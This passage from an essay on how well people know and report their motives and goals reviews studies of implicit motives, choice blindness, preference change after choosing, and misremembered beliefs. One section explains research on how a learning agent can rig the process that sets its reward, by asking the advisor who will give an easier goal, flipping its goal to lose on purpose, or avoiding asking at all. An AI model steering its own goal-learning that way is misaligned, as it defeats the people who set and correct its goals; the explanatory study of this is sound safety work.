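The low correlation could mean that people do not know what drives them, but there are several other possible explanations, some more convincing than others.

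Unreliable measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire).

Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for unreliable measurement, which raised their average correlation from 0.095 to 0.130. But they had usable reliability figures for the stories in only about a third of cases, and filled in the rest with the mean, 0.857. Those figures measure how well scorers agree, not how much a person's stories change from one week to the next.

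If we pessimistically assume that the true reliability is only 0.3 for the stories and 0.75 for the questionnaires, the corrected correlation is 0.095 / √(0.3 × 0.75) = 0.20, which is still only 4 per cent shared variance. For the correlation to reach 0.5, the reliability of the stories would have to be below 0.05, which would mean they measured almost nothing. Poor reliability makes the estimate uncertain, but two good measures that matched closely would not produce a correlation this low.

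A second possibility is that the two measures cover different things, though this mismatch seems to matter little. In the stories, people respond to a particular boxer or trapeze artist, while in questionnaires they describe their behaviour in general. Todd Thrash and colleagues found somewhat closer agreement when they wrote questionnaire items to match the scoring categories for the stories, but other researchers could not replicate this. Even when Schultheiss and colleagues tied matching items to the same pictures, the two measures shared no more than 3 per cent of their variance.

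McClelland suggested that people may also be reluctant to admit that they want power. The correlation for power is the lowest of the three, but its confidence interval overlaps with those of the other two, so the difference may be due to chance. Reluctance would not explain the low correlations for achievement and affiliation, since few people are ashamed of wanting to do well or to have friends.

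Some evidence suggests that people will admit to unflattering motives when asked directly. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports a survey of 568 participants in a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Asked which of four descriptions fitted them best, 54 per cent chose the selfish one and 6 per cent the competitive one. Admitting to selfishness in a game with strangers is probably easier than telling an employer that one likes giving orders, but the result makes it harder to assume that people mostly report flattering motives.

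McClelland's followers accept the low correlation and say their theory predicts it. If there are two systems, a questionnaire is a reasonable measure of only one of them. Köllner and Schultheiss add that the small positive correlation need not be a sign of even limited introspection, because something unrelated to motives, such as a participant's general mood, could raise both scores slightly.

This defence weakens the case that people are mistaken. When Ingrid ticks "I try to be in the company of friends as much as possible", she may be describing her self-attributed motive correctly. She does not know her implicit motives, but that matters only if the stories reflect something that affects her life.

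Story scores of implicit motives appear to be more than noise, because a mismatch between them and people's goals or self-attributed motives predicts lower well-being. Schüler and colleagues cite about ten studies in which people whose goals fitted their implicit motives felt better than people whose goals did not. In one of the studies they describe, Hugo Kehr followed managers for five months and found that a mismatch between implicit and self-attributed motives was associated with declining well-being, apparently because these managers had to push themselves harder. The effects on performance are less clear. In their own pilot study with 28 students, Schüler and colleagues expected those with a strong achievement motive to do better on a handgrip task when the instructions appealed to achievement. They found no such effect, though with so few people they could easily have missed one.

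The meta-analysis is best read as showing that a person's account of her motives can be accurate but omit a set of wants that also affects her. This omission is still a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on her account. For example, an employer who hires Ingrid for her love of teamwork may not foresee how she spends her evenings.

### Comparing stated wants with choices

The stories are an indirect yardstick, and people may do better when the question and the yardstick concern the same thing. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, gave participants 52 choices between earning money for themselves and earning it for a charity, and another 52 between two kinds of gift card. The amounts varied, so that one option could be worth up to six times as much as the other. For the charity choices, they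 fitted the rule

difference in value = *s* − *α* × *c*,

where *s* is the money for oneself, *c* is the money for charity, and *α* is how much a dollar for charity counts compared with a dollar for oneself. Someone with an *α* of 1 takes whichever amount is larger, and someone with an *α* near 0 always keeps the money. Suppose Tomás has an *α* of 0.5. Offered $3 for himself or $4 for the Red Cross, he keeps the money, because 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Offered $2 or $5, he gives it away, because 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5. The point at which he switches reveals his *α*.

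Participants also reported how much they had wanted each reward by adjusting the proportions of a two-coloured bar. The correlations between these reports and the fitted values ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. About half of the participants (only 30 people) had also given a report before making any choices, and those early reports were as accurate as the later ones. These participants can't have inferred their wants from choices they had not yet made, but they may have remembered how they behaved in similar situations or made choices to match their early reports.

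Carlson and his collaborators then ran five larger experiments, with 2,191 participants in all, described in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*. Some compared wishes to help others, where self-image is at stake, with wishes that have nothing to do with other people. Participants' reports correlated strongly with the preferences revealed by their choices. In another experiment, participants judged their own motives more accurately than independent observers did. When the researchers shifted people's preferences, the reports shifted too.

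The participants' advantage over observers need not come from introspection, as with the home-choosers in the studies by Morris and colleagues. These experiments also concern wants that a person can act on within the hour, not the motives that have shaped a career.

Choices are not always a better measure of motives than what people say. According to *How People Know Their Risk Preferences*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, what people say about their appetite for risk is more stable over time than their behaviour in experimental tasks, and it predicts other behaviour better. Results from different tasks also do not correlate strongly with each other.

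### Self-image bias

The 2,191 participants were accurate overall, but those whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. This is self-image bias, a distortion that protects a person's view of herself.

A high correlation can easily coexist with such a bias. Suppose three people have *α* values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The last two report theirs correctly, but the first is uncomfortable about her selfishness and reports 0.4, which makes her seem twice as generous as she is. The correlation between reports and true values is still 0.96. An overseer would probably care most about her, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show her error.

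Faulty memory seems to be one reason people misjudge their lasting motives. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, by Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, reports five experiments in which 3,190 participants tended to recall being more generous than they had been, even when accurate recall earned them money. The effect occurred chiefly in people whose choices had violated their own standards of fairness. Since they gave up money by misremembering, at least some of them probably believed what they said. Asked about her motives a year later, such a person may answer sincerely but rely on a memory of being more generous than she was. As far as anyone knows, language models have no self-image to protect, but training can also reward them for describing themselves favourably.

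Researchers can detect bias in how people judge motives without knowing the true motives. In *Self-Other Differences in Perceiving Why People Eat What They Eat*, more than 700 people rated 15 motives for eating, such as health or making a good impression, both for themselves and for a peer. On average, they rated the motives as stronger in the peer, though the size of the difference depended on the motive. If the participants were typical of their peers, accurate ratings would have produced matching averages, so they must have either understated their own motives or overstated their peers' motives.

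People's accounts of their motives can go wrong in more ways outside the laboratory. Small and Cook's *Using Interviews to Understand Why* lists five problems: deception, faulty recall, and biases towards giving reasons that sound reasonable, treating actions as intended, and naming a single motive. Only deception is clearly a matter of honesty, so an interviewer who wins someone's complete trust still faces the other four.

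### What friends know better

If people have blind spots about themselves, those who know them well may see what they miss. The psychologist Simine Vazire tested this in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). She had 165 people rate their own personalities, and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests, so she could compare the ratings with a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

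The most accurate rater depended on the trait. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard for others to see. Friends were the best judges of traits such as intelligence and creativity, where people's wish to think well of themselves can bias their self-ratings. All three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness, which anyone can see and few people mind admitting.

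Vazire calls this the self-other knowledge asymmetry. She studied traits and abilities, so extending the pattern to motives is a guess. If it does extend, Ingrid should know more than her friends about a private fear of failure, and they should know more than she does about how much she likes to be in charge. Her friends also have an advantage over the observers in the choice experiments, because they have seen her in many situations over many years. But they see only what she does around them, so a wish she has never had the chance to act on would be as invisible to them as to a stranger.

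## Learning about a goal and changing it

People's accounts of what they want often change over the years. Hanna, a medical student, told her tutor in September that she wanted to be a doctor. In March she tells him, "I want to be a teacher." She may have discovered what she already wanted, or she may have come to want something new, and her tutor can't tell which from her statement alone.

Hanna's goal *G(t)*, her belief about her goal *B(t)*, and her report *R(t)* can differ at any time *t*. Goal learning is a change in *B* while *G* stays the same, and goal change is a change in *G*, whether or not *B* also changes. Learning can come after change, as it would if Hanna lost interest in medicine in November but did not notice until March.

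### Four routes to the same sentence

Hanna may have corrected a false belief. Her parents are doctors who always told her she took after them, and she believed them. Over the winter she notices that she keeps swapping weekends on the ward for weekends coaching schoolchildren, and she concludes that she has wanted to teach since she was at school.

Or her final goal may have changed. In September she cared about treating patients for its own sake, but months of night shifts wore that away, and coaching gave her a new love of teaching.

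A third possibility is that only a derived goal changed. Hanna wants to live near her sick father for its own sake, and medicine was a way to do that and earn a good salary. She then learns that the health service will probably send her to a hospital 300 miles away, while the schools in her home town need teachers. Her final goal is the same as it was in September.

Finally, Hanna may have had no settled goal. She liked both careers and had never compared them. When her tutor asked, she heard herself say "I want to be a teacher", and after that she told her friends, applied for a course and stopped thinking about hospitals. In this case, she formed the goal by answering the question rather than reporting one she already had.

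Her tutor could tell these apart if he had the right evidence.

| What happened | Her choices before March | If a hospital near her father offers her a post | If nobody had asked her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She corrected a false belief | Already favour teaching | She still wants to teach | She would have wanted to teach anyway |
| Her final goal changed | Favour medicine, then shift | She still wants to teach | Her goal would have changed anyway |
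| A fact changed a derived goal | Favour medicine until she learns the fact | She goes back to medicine | She would have left anyway |
| Her answer settled the matter | Favour neither consistently | She probably keeps to her answer | She might have stayed in medicine |

Real cases are often mixtures, and Hanna's own memory of what she wanted in September may be unreliable. Nobody can observe the last column for any one student either, because the same winter can't be repeated without the tutor's question. But researchers can compare many people who have made a choice with many who have not, as psychologists have done since the 1950s.

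### The free-choice experiment

Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, tested in 1956 whether choosing something makes people want it more. He asked 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota to rate eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, each woman could choose one of two of the articles. Brehm told her that the pair came up at random, but in fact he used her ratings to offer her either two articles she liked almost equally or two that were some way apart. He boxed the one she chose, tied it with string and put it with her belongings. Then she rated all eight again. (At the end he explained the experiment and kept the toasters. Only two or three women were annoyed.)

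In one group, women chose between articles they had rated almost equally. Their rating of the chosen article then rose by 0.26 points and their rating of the rejected one fell by 0.66, so the gap widened by 0.92. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. For women with an easier choice, the gap widened by 0.62, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Another group received an article as a gift, without choosing, and their ratings of it did not change. All these figures allow for the tendency of extreme ratings to move back towards the middle.

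Leon Festinger, who supervised the research, explained such results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A woman who has rejected the radio feels uneasy when she thinks of its good points, so she comes to like it less. Daryl Bem later proposed instead that people infer what they like from what they choose, as they would for a stranger. On Bem's account, the woman may have changed only her belief about what she likes, not the preference itself.

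### How ratings spread when nothing has changed

Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that neither explanation may be necessary. They assumed that ratings reflect what people like but contain some error, and that people tend to choose what they like more. If so, a choice reveals something about a person's preference that her first ratings missed, and her second ratings will tend to agree with the choice even if her preference hasn't changed.

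Suppose 100 people have each rated a lamp and a radio at 6. Half of them actually like the lamp at 7 and the radio at 5, and the other half the reverse. Each rating is equally likely to be one point too high or too low, and these are the people whose errors happened to make the two items look equal. Everyone now chooses the item they actually like more and then rates both again, and this time the errors average out.

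| | First rating | True liking throughout | Average second rating | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen article | 6 | 7 | 7 | +1 |
| Rejected article | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

The ratings have spread by two points, although nobody's liking changed, only because the researcher sorted the articles by whether people chose them. Without the sorting, the lamp's average second rating is (50 × 7 + 50 × 5) / 100 = 6, the same as before. If people chose the article they liked more only three-quarters of the time, the spread would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. If they chose by tossing a coin, it would be zero.

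In this example, the report changes because the first one was slightly inaccurate, and neither the goal nor the belief has to change. A fifth possibility for Hanna, then, is that she answered carelessly in September.

Chen and Risen offered a proof that the artefact always makes ratings spread apart. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) built a model that satisfies the proof's assumptions but can produce the opposite pattern, which shows that the proof fails in general. The claim does hold when the two first ratings are identical, which is why the example starts from equal ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agreed that the classic design is flawed, but argued that decades of results in the same direction probably still reflect a real effect.

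Brehm's larger effect for close pairs fits dissonance, since a hard choice should cause more discomfort, but the same pattern can appear without any change in preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found it when they simulated participants with fixed preferences. Ratings spread after hard choices and hardly moved after easy ones, because an easy choice adds little information to the earlier ratings. Brehm had also left out 48 women who chose the article they had rated lower, while the gift group presumably still included women who would have done the same. He reported that leaving them out could not explain his main results.

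To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places between rankings. In the second group, the prints that students would later choose and reject moved apart by 1.75 places, before the students made the choice that was thought to cause the movement. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places in the first group and 0.94 in the second, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

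### The effect that remains

Other researchers then ran experiments that avoided the artefact. Some used Chen and Risen's late choosers for comparison, and others had people choose without seeing the options, so their choices could not reveal what they liked. Izuma and Murayama pooled four early experiments and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the field. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies covering 2,191 people. It found an effect of 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that selective publication explained it.

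Choosing seems to shift later ratings, but only moderately. If two groups' scores follow a bell curve and their averages differ by 0.40 standard deviations, about 66 per cent of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Studies of choice blindness, in which researchers mislead people about what they chose, provide similar evidence. Johansson (2013) found that people's later preferences followed the choice they believed they had made.

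These results don't show whether the goal changes. Ratings are self-reports, so a higher rating for the toaster could mean that a woman wants it more or that she now believes she always did. Her later choices would be better evidence.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, measured preferences by later choices. One of their gambles gave a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Some participants first saw this gamble next to an obviously worse one, such as the same gamble with a smaller top prize, and others saw it next to an obviously better one. Anyone who preferred more money would choose the gamble in the first group and reject it in the second, without learning anything about their own tastes. Everyone then chose between the original gamble and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Over eight such pairs, the 586 people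 in the main analysis picked the original gamble an average of 6.05 times if they had earlier chosen it and 6.02 times if they had earlier rejected it.

This is good evidence that picking a gamble does not in itself make people want it. It is weaker evidence against Festinger's theory, because dissonance requires a sacrifice and people who take the larger prize give nothing up. Gambles with stated odds also leave people less room to change their minds about what matters than toasters or careers do. The cause of the remaining effect is uncertain. Some brain-imaging studies suggest that preferences shift while people are deciding, not afterwards, and *Choice-induced preference change may be the result of fluctuating attention to attributes* proposes that preferences may change because people's attention moves between the options' attributes.

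### Choosing whom to ask

Computer scientists face the same distinction when they build an agent that must learn its goal while acting. They represent the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores everything that happens. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked when such an agent really learns its reward function, and when it can steer the learning process towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

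They define a learning process as a rule that takes a history *h*, meaning everything the agent has done and observed, and gives a probability for each possible reward function *R*. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine those probabilities and the agent only gathers evidence about which environment it is in. In symbols,

P(*R* given *h*) = sum over environments *μ* of P(*R* given *μ*) × P(*μ* given *h*).

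In goal learning, the agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but they don't affect P(*R* given *μ*), which connects the environment to the goal.

A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that the agent's plans cannot change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. This average is taken before the agent acts, and each reward function is weighted by its probability. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can still influence some unriggable processes.

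Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so a child who aims to be a banker will score 10, and a child who aims to be a doctor will score 1.

Suppose first that the parents agree, and that it is equally likely that both would say "banker" or both would say "doctor". The child gets the same answer whichever parent he asks, so the process is uninfluenceable.

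Now suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal is not determined until he picks a parent, so his choice influences his goal even though he can't predict how.

Finally, suppose the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor". He gets 10 by asking his mother and 1 by asking his father, so he asks his mother. From the outside he seems to be seeking guidance, but he has chosen his own goal.

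The incentive can be strong enough to make him do something worse for either career. Suppose he loses one point by asking his mother, whichever goal he ends up with.

| | Score for a would-be banker | Score for a would-be doctor | Goal he ends up with | Score he receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking his father is better whether the child wants to be a banker or a doctor. But he still asks his mother, because he compares a score of 9 under one goal with a score of 1 under the other.

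An agent can still exploit an unriggable learning process. In another example, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and it earns a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that reverses the goal, so that it earns the point if its colour loses. Whether or not the agent presses the button, each colour has a 50 per cent chance of being the one that must win for the agent to earn the point, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses the button, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

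An agent can also gain by not asking. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a small grid where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked, the agent counted each career as half of its goal, so it expected 4.9 from going straight to the money (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step it took). It learned to do that and avoid both parents. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's goal, which it would have received if it had asked.

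Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the goal to something the agent can't influence. For example, an agent told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour could write the instructions itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if it were told instead to follow the instructions that someone *would have* put there if the agent had never been switched on. However, this approach requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. They warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable.

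These results apply to idealised agents that know all the relevant probabilities, and real children do not adopt whatever career a parent names. But the results show why we should check whether a person chose a source of advice for the answer it would give. If Hanna asked a teacher friend for advice because she knew what he would say, her new certainty is poor evidence that she found anything out. Her behaviour alone may not show whether she learned about her goal or changed it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same optimal behaviour, so an observer also needs to know how the agent's goal depends on its actions.

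### Discovered and constructed preferences

So far, Hanna has usually had a goal that she could be right or wrong about. Economists disagree about how often people have one. In 1996 Charles Plott proposed that people have consistent underlying preferences but discover them only through experience. As Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe this literature, people learn their true tastes by consuming things, and even then incompletely. On this view, someone who orders oysters for the first time is guessing that she'll like them, and she has a better idea after a few plates.

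The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when they are asked for one. In their best-known experiments, people compared two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the first bet but asked a higher price to sell the second. If they had been consulting an existing preference, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times.

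Choices between snacks suggest something similar. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes an experiment in which people saw some pairs of snacks twice in one session. They were more likely to choose the same snack again when the pair reappeared sooner. If people changed their choices only because of independent slips, the interval should not have mattered, so something that guided the choices seems to have drifted during the session.

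The experience that Plott says reveals a taste could also create it. A person who likes oysters after the fifth plate may have discovered that she likes them or may have got used to them, and she would behave the same either way. Lichtenstein and Slovic's account does not easily explain why Carlson, Yu and Crockett's participants reported their wants as accurately before choosing as afterwards, which would be surprising if people built a preference from nothing each time they were asked. The two accounts are probably right about different wants. A person who has rented six flats knows how much she minds traffic, but Hanna at eighteen may have had no settled preference between two professions she had never tried.

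### Experiences that change what a person wants

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, discusses choices for which even perfect introspection would not be enough. Her main example is having a first child. Paul argues that nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before becoming one, and that becoming one can change what a person cares about most. When it does, the parent learns about her goals as they change. A childless woman who says "I wouldn't want that life" may be reporting her present preferences accurately and still be wrong about what she will want in two years. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to find out who she would become.

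Critics reply that the woman can ask other people. Millions of parents have made the same choice, and their reports and later behaviour are evidence about how someone like her would change. Paul accepts that nobody needs to be eaten by a shark to know that it is bad. But Paul argues that a person who overrides her own view of her future with statistics gives up something important about living her own life. That may be a good reason for the woman not to rely on statistics, but it doesn't apply to someone else who only wants to predict her future goals. Hanna's tutor, for example, has good reason to look at what became of earlier students who left medicine.

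Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about slower changes that people work towards on purpose. A student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music, though it mostly bores her now. She cannot yet say what is good about it, and she is taking the class to learn that. Callard argues that the student has a special kind of reason to attend, a "proleptic" reason, which is based on a value she grasps only dimly and expects to grasp better. As she learns why the music is worth caring about, she also comes to care about it, so there is no clear line between learning about her goal and changing it.

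A sceptic could object that the student already has an ordinary goal, to become someone who loves classical music. That goal explains why she goes to class, and the love she later develops results from going, much as strength results from lifting weights. Callard would reply that the earlier goal is too vague to guide her, since she doesn't yet know what she is trying to love. That reply is plausible for music, but it makes sincere reports harder to use as evidence. If the student says "I'm starting to see what I've been missing", she may be describing real progress, but a new recruit to a cult might say the same thing just as sincerely.

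### Answers that are decisions

Richard Moran holds that a rational person ordinarily says what she wants by making up her mind, and he treats her answer as a commitment. On his view, when Hanna says "I want to be a teacher", she is taking a position that she then has to live up to, rather than predicting her behaviour from the evidence. If she never applies for a course, her friends will probably accuse her of not following through before they accuse her of misjudging herself.

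Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list illustrates the difference. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. If "butter" is on the man's own list, the mistake is in his basket. On Moran's view, Hanna's statement is more like the shopper's list.

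But people often still want things they have decided against. A smoker can conclude that cigarettes are not worth it and still want one after dinner. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop and then finds at the table that his resolution has no force unless he makes it again. Moran accepts that people sometimes have to learn about their wants from evidence, as a patient might in therapy, and regards this as a kind of estrangement from oneself. So his view describes how self-knowledge works when a person's wants follow her judgment. Her answer alone does not show whether they do, so it helps to look at her behavior as well.

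### What a question can do to its answer

Hanna's "I want to be a teacher" can be true because she detected a goal she already had, or because saying it gave her the goal. If her tutor only wants to know whether to send her details of a teaching course, the difference hardly matters, provided the goal lasts. But if he wants to know why she was unhappy in medicine, or what she would have done if he had kept quiet, he needs her to report a goal she already had. If she gained the goal by answering, her answer partly reflects the effect of his question. He could have asked, "You've never really wanted to be a doctor, have you?" and received a different answer that also became true.

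Comparing Hanna's report with her later behaviour cannot show whether the tutor's question helped her learn about her goal or changed it, because she will apply for the course either way. The tutor needs evidence from before he asked, and with a single student the best evidence is how she spent her weekends until then. With more people, a questioner can also leave some unasked and see whether they behave differently, or have different people ask the question in different words. If the answers depend on who asks, the people answering may be flattering the questioner, or they may have had no settled goal to report. The same checks would be useful with an AI system that reflects on its goals when someone asks about them.

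## Do people notice when their goals change?

Suppose Hanna's final goal did change over the winter. Her tutor might ask, "Do you want something different from what you wanted in September?" To answer correctly, she has to know what she wants now, remember what she wanted then, and compare the two. Psychologists have mostly studied the memory step by looking at how people remember their past opinions, because an experimenter can change a person's opinion in an afternoon but can't easily change what that person wants from life.

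### Remembering an old opinion

In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their views on several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes how the students discussed bussing in small groups a couple of weeks later. The members of each group all agreed, except for one who was secretly working for the researchers and argued hard for the opposite view. Most groups moved towards his view. When the students tried to recall their original views, their answers were closer to their new views than to what they had actually said.

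*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) lists similar results from other researchers. Daryl Bem and H. K. McConnell reported the bias in 1970. Cathy McFarland and Michael Ross found it in people's memories of how satisfied they had been with someone they were dating, and Gregory Markus found it in memories of political opinions.

Political opinions are a difficult case, because some people may have had no opinion to remember. As Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) explain, Philip Converse found in the 1960s that individuals' answers to some survey questions varied almost randomly over time. He called these "non-attitudes", but found that people's views on more symbolic issues were much more stable. Someone who gave a random answer in 1960 and later misremembers it hasn't missed a change in her opinion.

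### How far memory follows a change of mind

Wolfe and Williams ran two experiments that compared people's initial beliefs, their later beliefs and their memory of the initial ones. At the start of term, psychology students rated how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only those with firm views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9). Six to eleven weeks later, 128 students in the first experiment and 117 in the second read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. They then rated their belief again. After the experimenter took that sheet away, they tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of term.

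The table reverses the scale for students who believed in spanking, so a low number always means a firm belief in the student's original position and 5 means unsure.

| | Original rating | Rating after reading | Recalled original rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, text disagreed with student | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, text agreed with student | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second experiment, text disagreed with student | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
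| Second experiment, text agreed with student | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, the ratings of students who read an opposing text shifted by 1.79 points on average. Their memories of their original ratings were off by 1.35 points in the same direction, about three-quarters of that shift. The proportion was the same in the second experiment.

This somewhat overstates the bias. These students were chosen because their first ratings were extreme, and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle, as in Brehm's study of toasters and radios. Students who read an agreeable text also drifted towards the middle, and they remembered their original ratings as 0.42 points more moderate than they had been. If we subtract their figures as a rough correction, the other students' memories still moved 60 to 70 per cent as far as their beliefs.

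Wolfe and Williams also found that the students whose beliefs changed most were the worst at remembering their original beliefs. That link is probably weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated both the change and the memory error from the same original rating. If a student carelessly circled 1 when she meant 3, and later gave 3 as both her current belief and her original one, she would seem to have changed her mind and forgotten about it.

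Students who recognised more sentences from the text or could list more of its evidence were no better at remembering their old beliefs. So careful reading doesn't seem to protect people from this error, though a null result in samples of this size can't rule out a small benefit.

The experiments are about beliefs, such as the belief that spanking works, rather than goals. Such a belief is closer to what Hanna learned about the hospital 300 miles away. A parent who stops believing that spanking works may stop wanting to spank her child, but she still wants the child to behave. The results are therefore most relevant to derived goals. People may well find it easier to remember a final goal they have pursued for years than a rating they gave in a questionnaire.

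### Working backwards from the present

Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people reconstruct their past attitudes. They start with their present attitude and adjust it using a theory about whether attitudes of that kind change:

recalled attitude = present attitude − change the person thinks has occurred.

Suppose Hanna rates her wish to teach at 8 out of 10 in March. If she thinks career wishes are stable, she will infer that it was about 8 in September, even if it was 3. But if she thinks medical school changes everyone, she may infer that it was 3, even if it was 8. On Ross's account, people can therefore miss a change that happened or report one that didn't happen. He thought the students in the bussing experiment had assumed their views were stable, which would explain why they missed the change.

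People sometimes report changes that don't show up in measurements. In research on attitude polarisation, people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue, such as the death penalty, and often say afterwards that they hold their original view more strongly. But Wolfe and Williams point out that the effect tends to disappear when researchers compare readers' ratings from before and after. The readers may have assumed that good arguments for their side must have strengthened their view.

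Another explanation is that people rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. A student who has just read several pages against spanking will find those arguments easier to recall than a vague feeling she had two months earlier, so she may use them to judge what she believed then. Wolfe and Williams think both explanations could be true. They ruled out a simpler possibility, that students anchored on their new rating because they had just written it down. In a follow-up experiment, some students recalled their old belief before they reported their new one, and the order made no difference.

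### Choice blindness

People don't always have to rely on memory to know what they chose, because others may tell them. They can then detect a mistake only if they compare what they are told with what they wanted. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that used a card trick to test whether people make that comparison.

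An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each participant chose from 15 pairs, and the experimenter asked for reasons on six of them. On three of those six, he used a second card hidden behind each photograph to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected.

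After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 118 participants and 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of the swaps, or 13 per cent, as they happened. They noticed no more than 27 per cent even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces looked very different. Adding the swaps that participants claimed in a later interview to have noticed brought the total to at most 26 per cent across all conditions.

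Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the woman in the swapped photograph, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Dark hair can't have been the reason for choosing a blonde, so researchers can identify these particular participants as having confabulated, which they couldn't do in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study. Others described the woman they had picked, for example by saying they liked her smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. These participants evidently still had their original reason but didn't notice that it no longer fitted.

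Independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and swapped ones. After a swap, participants were no more likely to laugh nervously or say they had no idea. They did question their own motives more often, but in only 5 per cent of explanations of swapped choices. An interviewer therefore could not have used confidence or detail as a sign that an answer was true.

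The researchers then asked the participants who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a swap in a hypothetical version of the experiment, and 84 per cent said they would. People who insist they would know if their preferences had changed may be making the same mistake.

### How robust the result is

Johansson and colleagues ran three smaller versions on computers before the main experiment. Participants noticed 19 per cent of the swaps when choosing between abstract patterns (20 people), 32 per cent with women's faces (22 people), and 37 per cent with men's faces (18 people). In the version with men's faces, eye-tracking confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. Results were similar for tastes and smells when researchers secretly switched the contents of sample containers. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall,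 and no more than half even when the two tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Detection rates depend heavily on how people are asked. In the main experiment, the researchers began the interview with open questions, such as what participants thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd. They ended by explaining the trick and inviting anyone who had noticed something similar to pick out the photographs. If they had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one extra detection. They also counted some detections that were probably guesses, in case participants had been too polite to speak up earlier.

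Suspicion also affects whether people notice the swaps. Participants who caught one swap watched more carefully for the next, and the researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps at once if they had been asked to look for them. People may therefore miss swaps partly because they trust the experimenter not to switch the cards, and someone surprised by the photograph in her hand may reasonably conclude that she pointed at the wrong one. The experiment measures how closely people monitor their choices when they have no reason for suspicion, as is usually the case when their tastes drift in everyday life.

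The preferences were probably weak, because the researchers had roughly matched the women in each pair for attractiveness and nothing depended on the choice. A patient who chose to keep her leg would notice if her surgeon's notes recorded the opposite choice. A goal such as becoming a teacher falls somewhere between these extremes, but it is harder to say where. Hanna has thought about it for months, but if her tutor's notes from September record that she was unsure about medicine, she may accept this without checking it against her memory.

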